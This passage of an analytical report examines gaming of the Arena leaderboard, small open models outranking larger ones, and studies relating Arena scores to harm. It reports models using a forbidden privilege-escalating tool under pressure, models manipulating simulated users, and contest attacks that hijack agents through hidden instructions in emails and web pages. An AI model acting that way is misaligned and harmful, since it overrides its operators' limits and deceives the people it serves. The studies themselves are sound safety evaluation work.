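A developer could also improve its ranking by publicly entering near-identical copies of its model, which breaks no voting rule. Suppose ten companies each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one company enters five copies instead of one, it has 5 of the 14 models and a 36% chance. Hays and colleagues proved that, with enough models and votes, extra copies of a competitive model help its developer even if visitors' votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly. The benefit comes from random error, as it does in private testing, but here all the versions stay on the board.

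In a simulation of votes based on Arena's published scores of January 2026, some models rose seven or more places when a single copy was added. The gains were larger on boards with few votes per pair of models, such as the coding and expert boards, and for models whose scores were close to those of many rivals. Companies do enter several similar models, such as the two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in the September table, but they have ordinary reasons to do so, such as customers wanting to know how a model performs at each setting.

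### Defences, and who pays Arena

Arena already blocks bots, limits how often one network address can vote and looks for suspicious voting patterns. Fleisig and colleagues suggest also verifying voters' accounts and stopping people from viewing many battles without voting. To protect against chosen prompts, Arena could group prompts and give each group a fixed weight. This would change what the ranking measures, because somebody would have to decide how much coding prompts or Hungarian prompts should count.

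They also tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It is based on a variant of the Borda count used in Nauru, where manipulation seems to have been less effective than in Kiribati. With the new formula, the largest gain from entering extra models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models before the votes come in. If a model then outscored one that its developer had ranked above it, the leaderboard would lower its score to match. Suppose a company enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 1 scores 1495 and copy 2 scores 1503, copy 2 is lowered to 1495. If the scores are the other way round, both stay as they are. In either case, the company's best score is copy 1's, so it gains nothing by entering the second copy.

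The weakness of this method is that a developer may not know which of its models is better, and a wrong guess would lower a good model's ranking. Hays and colleagues therefore offer a version that applies the correction only where the confidence intervals overlap, so once there are enough votes to separate two models, the votes determine their order.

In their audit, Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every version that a developer tests, limit private testing to perhaps three versions at a time, and retire the same share of proprietary and open models. They also asked it to publish a full list of retired models and return to the sampling method that Chiang and colleagues had proposed, which samples more often the pairs of models whose results are least certain. Arena agreed to mark retired models and to add the provisional label. It did not agree in its reply to publish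 the scores of unreleased versions, which developers still test under code names.

Publishing the score of every version tested would help outsiders the most. If a model came second after 26 other versions had scored 30 points lower, readers would know that its developer had searched for a version that visitors like. Publishing every score would also reveal unfinished products. Some companies might refuse to accept this, and the site would then lose early access to their models.

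Arena now has a financial reason to keep those companies satisfied. In September 2025 it began selling AI developers and other businesses detailed evaluations based on its visitors' activity. Arena (2026) put the annualised revenue at $100 million in June, more than three times the December rate, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). The company's chief executive acknowledged that this income is not recurring and depends on how much customers use the service.

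Customers who buy these evaluations learn more about what visitors prefer, which could help them train for the ranking. But Arena has a commercial reason to keep the ranking fair, since its evaluations would be worth little if nobody trusted them. The audit's data end in April 2025, five months before the paid service began, so they can't show whether the new revenue has affected how Arena tests, samples or retires models.

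## Small open models that outranked larger ones

Small open-weight models have several times outranked much larger ones on Arena, with no evidence of vote rigging. Each case could mean that parameter count is a poor guide to capability, that votes are a poor guide, or both. Ability tests can help distinguish between these explanations.

### Command R+ and Gemma 2 in 2024

In April 2024 Cohere released the weights of Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters. On 9 April it ranked sixth on Arena, above every other non-proprietary model and one version of GPT-4, as Willison noted in *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena*. *Command R+*, a newsletter post Ruder wrote while at Cohere, called the model the first close to GPT-4's performance that researchers could download. Command R+ plausibly beat a larger model, but this is unproven because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's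 size.

The order has since reversed. On the text board of 18 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked the March 2023 version of GPT-4 302nd, the June 2023 version 313th and Command R+ 322nd. An updated Command R+ from August 2024 ranked 312th, with the same score as the June 2023 GPT-4.

Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2.6 billion parameters, was a more extreme case. Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues wrote in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (31 July 2024) that it "surpasses all GPT-3.5 models" on Arena. VentureBeat reported its score as 1130, compared with 1117 for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1114 for Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B.

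Google's statement fits those scores, but a 13-point lead means winning only 52% of decisive votes. Google reported a 10-point margin of error for Gemma 2 2B's score. Neowin's *Google takes on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini with the new Gemma 2 2B* listed the score as 1126, which would put GPT-3.5 Turbo within that margin. VentureBeat also wrote that the two rivals had ten times more parameters, although OpenAI had not disclosed the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

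The comparison with Llama 2 70B is firmer because Meta published that model's size. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's new Gemma 2 model outperforms larger LLMs with fewer parameters* reports that Gemma 2 2B outranked Llama 2 70B, which has about 27 times as many parameters. In November 2026, Gemma 2 2B ranked 353rd, still above Mixtral 8x7B (355th) and Llama 2 70B (373rd). But two other versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo were now ahead of it, at 341st and 351st, so Google's statement no longer holds.

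LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024, after both announcements, so it may explain part of both reversals. The prompts and the competing models have also changed, and the ranks alone don't show how much each change contributed.

### Gemma 4's rank in 2026

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026. It is a better case to study because many of the models it outranked have published sizes. Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has about 26 billion but uses only 3.8 billion for each token because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most parameters are in separate groups called experts. For each token, every layer selects eight of its 128 experts and adds one that it always uses.

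Google said in its launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, that two Gemma 4 models ranked third and sixth among open models on Arena's text board and that Gemma 4 "outcompetes models 20x its size". A chart on Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemma 4*, gives scores of 1451 for the 31B model and 1442 for the other. (A table on the same page has 1452 and 1441.) The chart gives 1354 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. By the rating formula, the 31B model's 97-point lead means that it would win about 64% of decisive votes against gpt-oss-120b.

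Third place was close to a tie. GLM-5 had 1456, Kimi K2.5 had 1455 and the largest Qwen3.5 model had 1450, so 6 points separated first place among open models from fourth. The Gemma team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists the scores of 19 June with their margins of error, and Gemma's margin is wider than this 6-point gap. The table shows some of these scores, with each model's total parameters and the number it uses per token.

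| Rank | Model | Score | Total parameters | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (thinking) | 1458 ± 5 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| 37 | GLM-5 | 1457 ± 5 | 744 billion | 40 billion |
| 43 | Gemma 4 31B | 1451 ± 8 | 31 billion | 31 billion |
| 44 | Kimi K2.5 (thinking) | 1450 ± 4 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| 57 | Qwen3.5 397B | 1444 ± 4 | 397 billion | 17 billion |
| 61 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1438 ± 8 | 26 billion | 3.8 billion |
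| 63 | DeepSeek V4 Flash (thinking) | 1436 ± 5 | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| 157 | Gemma 3 27B | 1366 ± 4 | 27 billion | 27 billion |

Gemma 4 31B tied with Kimi K2.5, which has 32 times as many parameters in total. But the two models use about the same number of parameters per token, which determines most of the calculation, and Qwen3.5 397B uses little more than half as many. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion per token, so Gemma 4 31B does roughly six times as much calculation per token despite being smaller in total. The 26B model's ranking is more surprising than the 31B model's because the 26B model is small by both measures.

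A model's rank is hard to interpret without a date, because it can fall when developers release better-liked models. Gemma 4 31B had fallen from third to eighth among open models by June for this reason, although its score had not changed. Its overall rank was 43rd in June, 80th on 18 November and 84th on 22 November, according to Arena (2026).

The 31B model still outranked several well-known proprietary models in November. This table combines the ranks from 18 November with the scores and prices Arena listed a few days earlier.

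| Rank | Model | Score | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | GPT-5.1 (high) | 1455 ± 4 | $5 |
| 80 | Gemma 4 31B | 1452 ± 7 | $0.47 |
| 82 | Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 1450 ± 3 | $75 |
| 91 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1445 ± 2 | $10 |
| 92 | GPT-4.5 Preview | 1445 ± 6 | $150 |
| 102 | GPT-5.1 | 1438 ± 4 | $5 |
| 103 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1437 ± 7 | $0.29 |
| 104 | GPT-5.2 (high) | 1437 ± 4 | $7 |
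| 115 | o3 | 1432 ± 4 | $8 |

Gemma 4 31B was clearly ahead of GPT-5.2, o3 and the standard setting of GPT-5.1, since their intervals don't overlap its own. It was level with Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. Its rank spread was 60 to 100, and the 26B model's was 83 to 125.

None of these proprietary models has a published size. People infer that they are larger partly from their prices, because larger models usually cost more to run. GPT-4.5 cost about 320 times as much per output token as Gemma 4 31B and may well be far larger. But prices also include profit and depend on how efficiently a company uses its computers, so they can't show that GPT-5.2, at $7, is larger than o3 or smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

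### Gemma 4 on science, coding and agent tests

Artificial Analysis tested the new models in April 2026 with one version of its Intelligence Index. The index scores in this table are from its *Gemma 4* (2026), and the Arena scores are from Google DeepMind's page for the same month.

| Model | Arena score | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1451 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1442 | 31 |
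| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 1425 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (reasoning) | 1404 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1365 | 10 |

The Arena score for DeepSeek V3.2 belongs to an experimental version. Both measures put the four newer models far above Gemma 3. Among those four, the two that visitors liked best had the lowest index scores. The 26B model scored 11 points below DeepSeek V3.2 on the index but would win about 52% of decisive votes against it.

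A comparison with GPT-5 shows the same split. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gives GPT-5 a score of 39 on the same version of the index at its low reasoning setting, equal to Gemma 4 31B, and 42 at medium. The high setting presumably scores at least 42. In November, GPT-5 at its high setting had an Arena score of 1435, two points below the 26B model, which scored 31 on the index. The 31B model was therefore close to GPT-5's lower settings in general capability, but the 26B model was well behind GPT-5 at its high setting despite their nearly equal Arena scores.

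Qwen3.5 27B scored higher overall than Gemma 4 31B, mostly because it was better at agent tasks. Both scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Gemma led by 43% to 40% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and by 36% to 33% on one agent test, Terminal-Bench Hard, where a model works at a computer's command line. The gap in agent work was larger for Gemma 4 26B, which scored 32 on the company's Agentic Index, against 44 for a Qwen model that also uses about 3 billion parameters at a time.

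Google's own tests allow a comparison of sizes within the Gemma 4 family, whose models share much of their training. E4B and E2B are versions for phones and small computers.

| Test | 31B | 26B-A4B | 12B | E4B | E2B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 84.3% | 82.3% | 78.8% | 58.6% | 43.4% | 42.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding problems) | 80.0% | 77.1% | 72.0% | 52.0% | 44.0% | 29.1% |
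| Terminal-Bench Hard | 36% | 14% | 18% | 8% | 3% | 4% |
| τ²-bench telecom (customer support) | 69.3% | 43.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 19.7% | 3.1% |

The 31B and 26B models differ by only 2 or 3 percentage points on the science and coding questions. They differ by 13 points on Arena, which means the 31B model gets about 52% of decisive votes. But the 31B model solves more than twice as many tasks on Terminal-Bench Hard. The 12B model also beats the 26B model on both agent tests. It has fewer than half as many total parameters but uses about three times as many per token, so parameters used per token may matter more than total parameters for agent work.

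Since April, Artificial Analysis has replaced many of the tests in its index with harder ones. On the version in use in November, its *Gemma 4 31B* gives the model a score of 4, compared with a median of 10 for open models of similar size. This score can't be compared with the earlier 39, because the two versions use different scales. But Artificial Analysis also reports that the model solved none of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 or in FrontierCode, a test of software engineering. On the text board in November, it was 74 points behind the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, so visitors would still prefer its answer to the leader's in about 40% of decisive battles.

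### A capable model with a low rank

gpt-oss-120b, which Gemma 4 beat easily, did much better on ability tests than its rank suggests. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis called it the most intelligent American open-weight model (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company placed it above OpenAI's o3-mini and below o4-mini, o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B.

Arena's ranking mostly matches that order. On 18 November 2026, o3, o4-mini and the versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B in that comparison all ranked above gpt-oss-120b, which was 221st. At its standard setting, o3-mini ranked 226th, and at its high setting it ranked 210th.

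Gemma 3 27B's ranking is harder to reconcile with its test scores. It ranked 206th with a score of 1365 ± 4, while gpt-oss-120b scored 1352 ± 4, so visitors preferred Gemma 3 by a small but clear margin. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* gives gpt-oss-120b 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, nearly double Gemma 3's 42.4%.

| Compared with gpt-oss-120b | GPQA Diamond | Arena score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 percentage points higher | 100 points higher |
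| Gemma 3 27B | 38 percentage points lower | 13 points higher |

Settings may explain some of this. OpenAI's model can reason for a short or a long time, and Arena may have run it at a lower setting than the one that produced the 80.1%. But the lower setting would have to hurt its performance a great deal to put it below a model that does not reason before answering. A reader who used Arena to find the open models best at science would have chosen Gemma 3 over gpt-oss-120b.

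### Better training

Comparing Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 gives the strongest evidence that small models really have improved. Gemma 4 31B is only slightly larger than Gemma 3 27B, but its GPQA score is twice as high and its success rate on Terminal-Bench Hard is 36%, up from 4%. Arena visitors noticed the improvement, rating it 85 points higher, enough to win 62% of decisive votes against Gemma 3. Gemma 4 26B also far outscored Gemma 3 27B while using a seventh as many parameters per token.

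In *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, Raschka guesses that the training data and methods account for much of the increase, because the model's basic design changed less than its scores did. Google has not published an experiment that varies one factor at a time, so he can't say how much each contributed. Gemma 4 can also reason at length before it answers, which Gemma 3 could not. Part of the gain therefore comes from extra computation while answering, which model size and training compute don't measure.

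If better training is the main explanation, size is a poor guide to capability across generations, even if it is a good one within a generation. Gemma 4 E2B, which uses 2.3 billion parameters at a time, scored 15 on the April index, while Gemma 3 27B scored 10. But within the Gemma 4 family, the 31B model led on every test in the table above.

Training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model, has a similar weakness. A common estimate is

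training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

Google has not published how many tokens it trained Gemma 4 on. It lists the 10,240 chips it used to pretrain the 31B model, but not how long they ran. If Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Kimi K2.5 each trained on 15 trillion tokens, Gemma 4 31B would have taken 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations and Kimi K2.5 2.9 × 10²⁴, although Kimi K2.5 is 32 times larger in total size. The 26B model would have taken 3.4 × 10²³, an eighth as much as the 31B model. Compute would explain why Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.5 are close in the rankings, but not why Gemma 3 27B is so far behind them, unless Gemma 3 27B trained on far fewer tokens.

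### Learning from a larger model

A small model can also learn from a larger one through distillation. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. In distillation, the small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that the "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. Each example provides more information because the probabilities also show how likely the other tokens were.

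Nanda and colleagues credited distillation for the "outsized results" of Gemma 2 2B. Google also trained Gemma 3 by distillation and says Gemma 4's pretraining was similar, so Gemma 4 was probably distilled from a larger model too. Google says it built Gemma 4 from the research and technology behind Gemini 3.

When a small model is distilled from a larger one, its own training compute is a misleading sign of its capability, because the figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A company may spend an enormous amount on a large model and then pass on much of its ability to a small one for a fraction of the cost. The small model's high rank would then partly result from the compute used to train the large one.

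A small model has less room to store facts, however, which limits what it can learn from a teacher. On AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer, Gemma 4 31B scored −45 in April and DeepSeek V3.2 scored −21. In a later version of the test, Gemma 4 31B answered about 20% of the questions correctly. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer about 86% of the time instead of declining. The much smaller E4B scored −20, presumably because it declined more often, so size does not fully explain Gemma 4 31B's low score.

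### Appeal in conversation

Tuning for conversation is the best explanation for Gemma 4's lead over Qwen3.5 27B on Arena. Gemma leads by 47 points, which means it would win 57% of decisive votes between the two. Size and general capability can't explain this lead, because the models are about the same size and Qwen did slightly better on the April index. Length and formatting probably can't explain much of it either, because style control removes their average effect.

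Tone and a readiness to answer every question could also affect Gemma's ranking, and style control does not adjust for either. But a greater willingness to guess probably doesn't explain the difference between Gemma and Qwen3.5 27B, which scored −42 on AA-Omniscience, nearly as low as Gemma. Skill in many languages might explain it, since Google trained Gemma 4 on more than 140. That would be a real ability that tests in English miss.

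Google cited Gemma 4's Arena ranking prominently, but there is no direct evidence that it tuned the model for Arena votes. A developer can also test several private versions and release the one voters like best. The experiment by Singh and colleagues showed that training on Arena data can make a model's answers more appealing without improving its knowledge. When a small model outranks a larger one for this reason, it has not matched the larger model's ability, so the ranking is no reason to revise one's view of how much size or compute matters.

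### Prompts that small models already answer well

Fradkin and colleagues' results on accuracy suggest that a larger model gains few votes on everyday prompts that a small one already answers well. This is probably the main reason Gemma 4 31B won 40% of decisive votes against Gemini 4 Carbon in the same month that it failed every task in Terminal-Bench 4.0.

It also fits the comparison between the two Gemma models, which visitors could hardly tell apart although one finished far more agent tasks than the other. Extra size and compute may still add a lot of ability, but mainly on work that few visitors ask for in a chat. Gemma 4's rank would then be weak evidence that scale no longer matters, because it is based on the kind of prompt where scale matters least.

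These explanations can all be true at once, but they have different implications for risk assessment. With better training and distillation, a small model can have abilities that once required a much larger one, so a rule of thumb that treats small models as harmless would become outdated. But a small model's high rank may also exaggerate its abilities if it comes from conversational appeal or easy prompts.

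Smaller models are also easier to obtain and run, which matters for misuse whatever their rank. Gemma 4 31B needs 64 gigabytes of memory in its original form, but Google also offers a compressed version that needs about 19 and fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. Kimi K2.5 would need about 500 gigabytes at roughly four bits per parameter, so it would have to run on a server. Visitors' votes don't clearly rank either model above the other, but far more people could run Gemma at home. Google reports that Gemma 4 broke content rules less often than Gemma 3, but anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the model to stop refusing requests.

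## Studies that compare Arena scores with measures of harmful behaviour

Highly ranked models could be more dangerous than others because they know more, or less dangerous because their developers trained them more carefully. A few studies have tested this by comparing a measure of harm with Arena scores, or another measure of capability, across ten or more models. They found that hazardous knowledge rises steeply with capability. A model's tendency to misbehave and its resistance to attackers are much less closely related to capability, and most of these studies are too small to show whether they are related at all.

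### Hazardous knowledge

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether popular safety tests measure anything that capability tests do not. They first needed one capability score per model. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, such as MMLU and school maths problems, and rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weights that spread the models out most when one adds up the results:

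capability score = w₁ × test 1 + w₂ × test 2 + … + w₁₂ × test 12

This single number accounts for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the largest models, scored 4.85, and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, scored −7.56.

The table shows the rank correlation between this score and each safety test. A positive figure means that more capable models tended to have worse results. The intervals are rough and based on the assumption that all 26 models took every test.

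| Test | Worse result | Correlation with capability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Knows more hazardous biology | 0.88 | 0.74 to 0.94 |
| WMDP, cyberattack | Knows more about attacking computers | 0.86 | 0.71 to 0.94 |
| WMDP, chemistry | Knows more hazardous chemistry | 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's opinion back more often | 0.67 | 0.38 to 0.84 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does more harm in text adventure games | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
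| Jailbreaks written by an AI | Gives in to more harmful requests | 0.43 | 0.05 to 0.70 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Gives in to more harmful requests | 0.31 | −0.08 to 0.63 |
| ETHICS | Misjudges more everyday moral questions | −0.82 | −0.92 to −0.64 |

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusal training.

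Ren and colleagues also included Arena scores as a test of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. The scores had a correlation of 0.62 with capability, slightly below the average correlation of 0.68 between ability tests. The researchers concluded that human-preference ratings mostly measure capability, so a developer who presents a higher rating as progress on safety is relabelling a gain in capability.

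The correlation of 0.62 between Arena scores and capability, and the 0.88 between capability and hazardous biology, together limit how Arena scores can relate to hazardous biology:

0.62 × 0.88 ± √((1 − 0.62²)(1 − 0.88²)) = 0.54 ± 0.38

If both figures describe the same models, the correlation between Arena scores and knowledge of hazardous biology is between about 0.16 and 0.92. In that case, higher-ranked models had more of this knowledge on average, though perhaps only slightly more.

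These models are all from 2024 or earlier and differ greatly in size. The relation would be much weaker among today's top ten, for the same reason that Arena scores and ability tests diverge there. WMDP also measures knowledge, and a model could answer every question correctly but still be unable to guide anyone through laboratory work.

### Readiness to use a forbidden tool

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would use a dangerous ability if they had one. They gave each model a task, such as retrieving log files from a computer, and two tools that could do it. They told the model not to use one of the tools and explained the harm it would cause. In the log file task, the forbidden tool gained higher access rights without authorisation.

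Every time the model called the safe tool, it got an error message and learned that the fault was not its own. After 12 turns, or sooner if the model gave up, it received a message that increased the pressure, for example by bringing the deadline closer or threatening to replace the model. There were up to 12 such messages, from increasingly senior people. The test ended when the model used the forbidden tool or the messages ran out.

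The researchers wrote 979 scenarios about cyberattack, biological weapons, chemical weapons and self-proliferation (models copying themselves or acquiring resources). They paired each scenario with each of six kinds of pressure, which gave 5,874 tests. A model's score is the share of tests in which it ever used the forbidden tool, averaged over the four subjects. The last column shows the results when the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings.

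| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
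| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

Across these 12 models, Sehwag and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.10 with Arena scores. Their text describes it as a correlation between Arena score and safety, but the caption of their chart implies that it is between Arena score and misbehaviour, so the direction is unclear. The standard way to calculate an interval converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly the same at every value:

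artanh(0.10) ± 1.96/√(12 − 3) = 0.10 ± 0.65

The 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.50 to 0.64, or from −0.64 to 0.50 if the sign is reversed. This excludes a correlation as strong as the 0.93 between Arena scores and the Epoch index, but includes moderate correlations in either direction. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that capability is "largely decoupled" from safety, but 12 models are too few to establish that.

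Individual pairs of models are better evidence against using rank as a guide to harmful behaviour. In November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 13 points ahead of o3 on Arena's text leaderboard. Under full pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool in 79.0% of tests and o3 did so in 10.5%, a difference that could not have been predicted from their Arena scores.

Renaming the tool changes the percentages a great deal but barely changes the order of the models (the rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.93). Pressure changes the order more (the rank correlation between the first two columns is 0.64). Gemini 2.0 Flash would have looked like one of the best-behaved models in a safety test without pressure, where it has the third-lowest rate, but it has the second-highest rate under pressure.

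When a model gives up on the job, which is arguably the right thing to do, the test continues with another message and more pressure. GPT-4o gave up at 52% of the pressure levels and still ended with a score of 46.1%. Four of the 12 models (o3, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also helped to write or check the scenarios, which may have affected their results.

Using the forbidden tool also takes no skill, since the model only has to call it by name. Sehwag and colleagues designed the test this way to separate a model's propensity to misbehave from its ability, which makes a weak relation with capability less surprising. The design also means the score does not measure how dangerous a model is. Llama 3.1 8B misbehaved six times as often as o3, but it could do much less harm with real tools.

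### Manipulation in conversation

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found what looks like a strong link between Arena scores and misbehaviour. In the study, 13 models each held 1,000 short conversations with a simulated person who wanted advice, for example on where to invest a pension. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the person and also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 tactics, such as inventing facts, creating false urgency and emotional blackmail.

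Of the 13 models, four averaged more than 30 points out of 150 for manipulation: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V3.2. Twelve of the 13 had Arena scores in May 2026, and only these four and GPT-5.4, which was much less manipulative, scored above 1420. Yue and colleagues suggest that greater capability may increase the risk of manipulation, but that training can prevent it, as with GPT-5.4.

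Chance alone would rarely produce this pattern. There are 495 ways to choose four models out of 12, and only five of them take all four from the top five. If manipulation had nothing to do with Arena scores, the probability would be

5/495 = 1.0%

But Yue and colleagues chose the cut-off of 1420 after seeing the scores, and DeepSeek V3.2 is only just above it, at 1424. The table shows the same calculation for other cut-offs.

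| Cut-off | Models above it | How many of the four most manipulative | Probability of at least that many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1460 | 3 | 2 | 24% |
| 1440 | 4 | 3 | 7% |
| 1420 | 5 | 4 | 1% |
| Low enough to add one more model | 6 | 4 | 3% |

The chosen cut-off gives the most impressive figure of any cut-off, so a test that uses the models' ranks instead is fairer. The four most manipulative models ranked first, third, fourth and fifth of the 12 on Arena, which adds up to 13. Only seven of the 495 possible groups of four have a total that low, so the probability of such a result by chance is 1.4%, or 2.8% counting equally extreme results in the other direction. The pattern is therefore probably not luck, but several things besides capability could explain it.

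The seven models below the cut-off are mostly small or old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They differ from the top five in age, size and training as well as in Arena score. Three of the four most manipulative models wrote longer replies than any other model except GPT-5.4, so the judge had more text in which to find tactics.

The instructions given to the models are a bigger problem. Yue and colleagues told each model that it had a hidden performance target, described the person's weaknesses, and told it never to mention the target. Before every reply, the model had to write down how it planned to reach its goal. A model that follows instructions well will score higher on this test, even if it would never manipulate anyone unprompted. The scores therefore reflect obedience and skill as well as the propensity to manipulate, and both obedience and skill could easily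 rise with capability.

A model's instructions can change its scores for harmful behaviour considerably. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek V3.2 to be objective and respect the person's autonomy, its scores fell by 1.41 points out of 10 for encouraging dependence and by 1.03 for emotional blackmail.

The judge's instructions also inflate the scores. The judge had to look for as many tactics as possible and avoid giving a zero if the model had planned a tactic and used it even slightly. It also read the models' written plans, which the simulated person could not see. Human annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, and their scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the judge's. The two sets of scores therefore share only about a fifth of their variation (0.46² = 0.21), though Yue and colleagues consider the correlation strong support for the judge. Averaging over 1,000 conversations reduces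 random errors but not a consistent bias for or against one model's way of writing.

### Public attack contests

Attack contests recruit members of the public to make AI models misbehave, much as Arena recruits them to compare answers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in emails, web pages and other material the agents read. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and did not reveal this in its final reply. The contestants did not know which model they were attacking.

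A study by Dziemian and colleagues covered about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study compared these rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, not Arena scores. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to hijack, but the 95% interval, from about −0.74 to 0.29, includes zero.

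Attack success rates differed more clearly between developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5, so greater capability may help a model resist attacks when training is otherwise similar. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, and their companies' models were among those tested.

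*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier, larger contest, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. According to Dziemian and colleagues, the paper also found that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

Both contests also show why a low success rate is not the same as safety. If every attempt were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% chance each time would succeed at least once in 100 attempts with a probability of

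1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 0.39

and in 1,000 attempts with a probability of over 99%. With an 8.5% chance, 100 attempts would almost certainly be enough. In the 2025 contest's follow-up tests, which used a selected set of attacks, ten tries were enough to bring the success rate close to 100% for most models. Differences in resistance therefore matter most when a developer can limit how often someone tries.

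### Why the results differ

Hazardous knowledge correlates closely with capability because a model learns both from the same material. The chemistry in student exams overlaps with the chemistry in the WMDP benchmark, so a model that has learned more of one has usually learned more of the other.

A model's propensity depends more on what developers reward after it has learned most of its knowledge. Two companies can start with equally capable models, and one might train its model to stop when a safe method fails while the other trains its model to finish the job. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found signs of such differences in *Libra-Leaderboard*, which tested 26 models on 57 sets of safety questions. Models from the same organisation had more similar results than models from different organisations, and commercial models were generally safer than open ones. The top-ranked model was Claude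 3.5 Haiku, from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line.

Greater capability can make a model more or less resistant to attack. A more capable model may be better at detecting that an instruction in an email did not come from its user. It may also correctly interpret a disguised request that a weaker model would misinterpret, and carry it out more competently. These effects could partly cancel out, which would explain why Ren and colleagues found that capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak, while in the later contest they tended to be more resistant to attack.

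Unreliable safety tests also weaken the correlations. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tested 13 open models with every combination of prompts and scoring methods from five safety tests. Changing the scoring method affected the results more than changing the prompts did. The tests mostly agreed on which models would help with fraud, but not on privacy or hate. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that the safety ranking of 26 small models changed substantially between sets of tests.

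A standard formula shows how much this matters. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that does not come from measurement error, and

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

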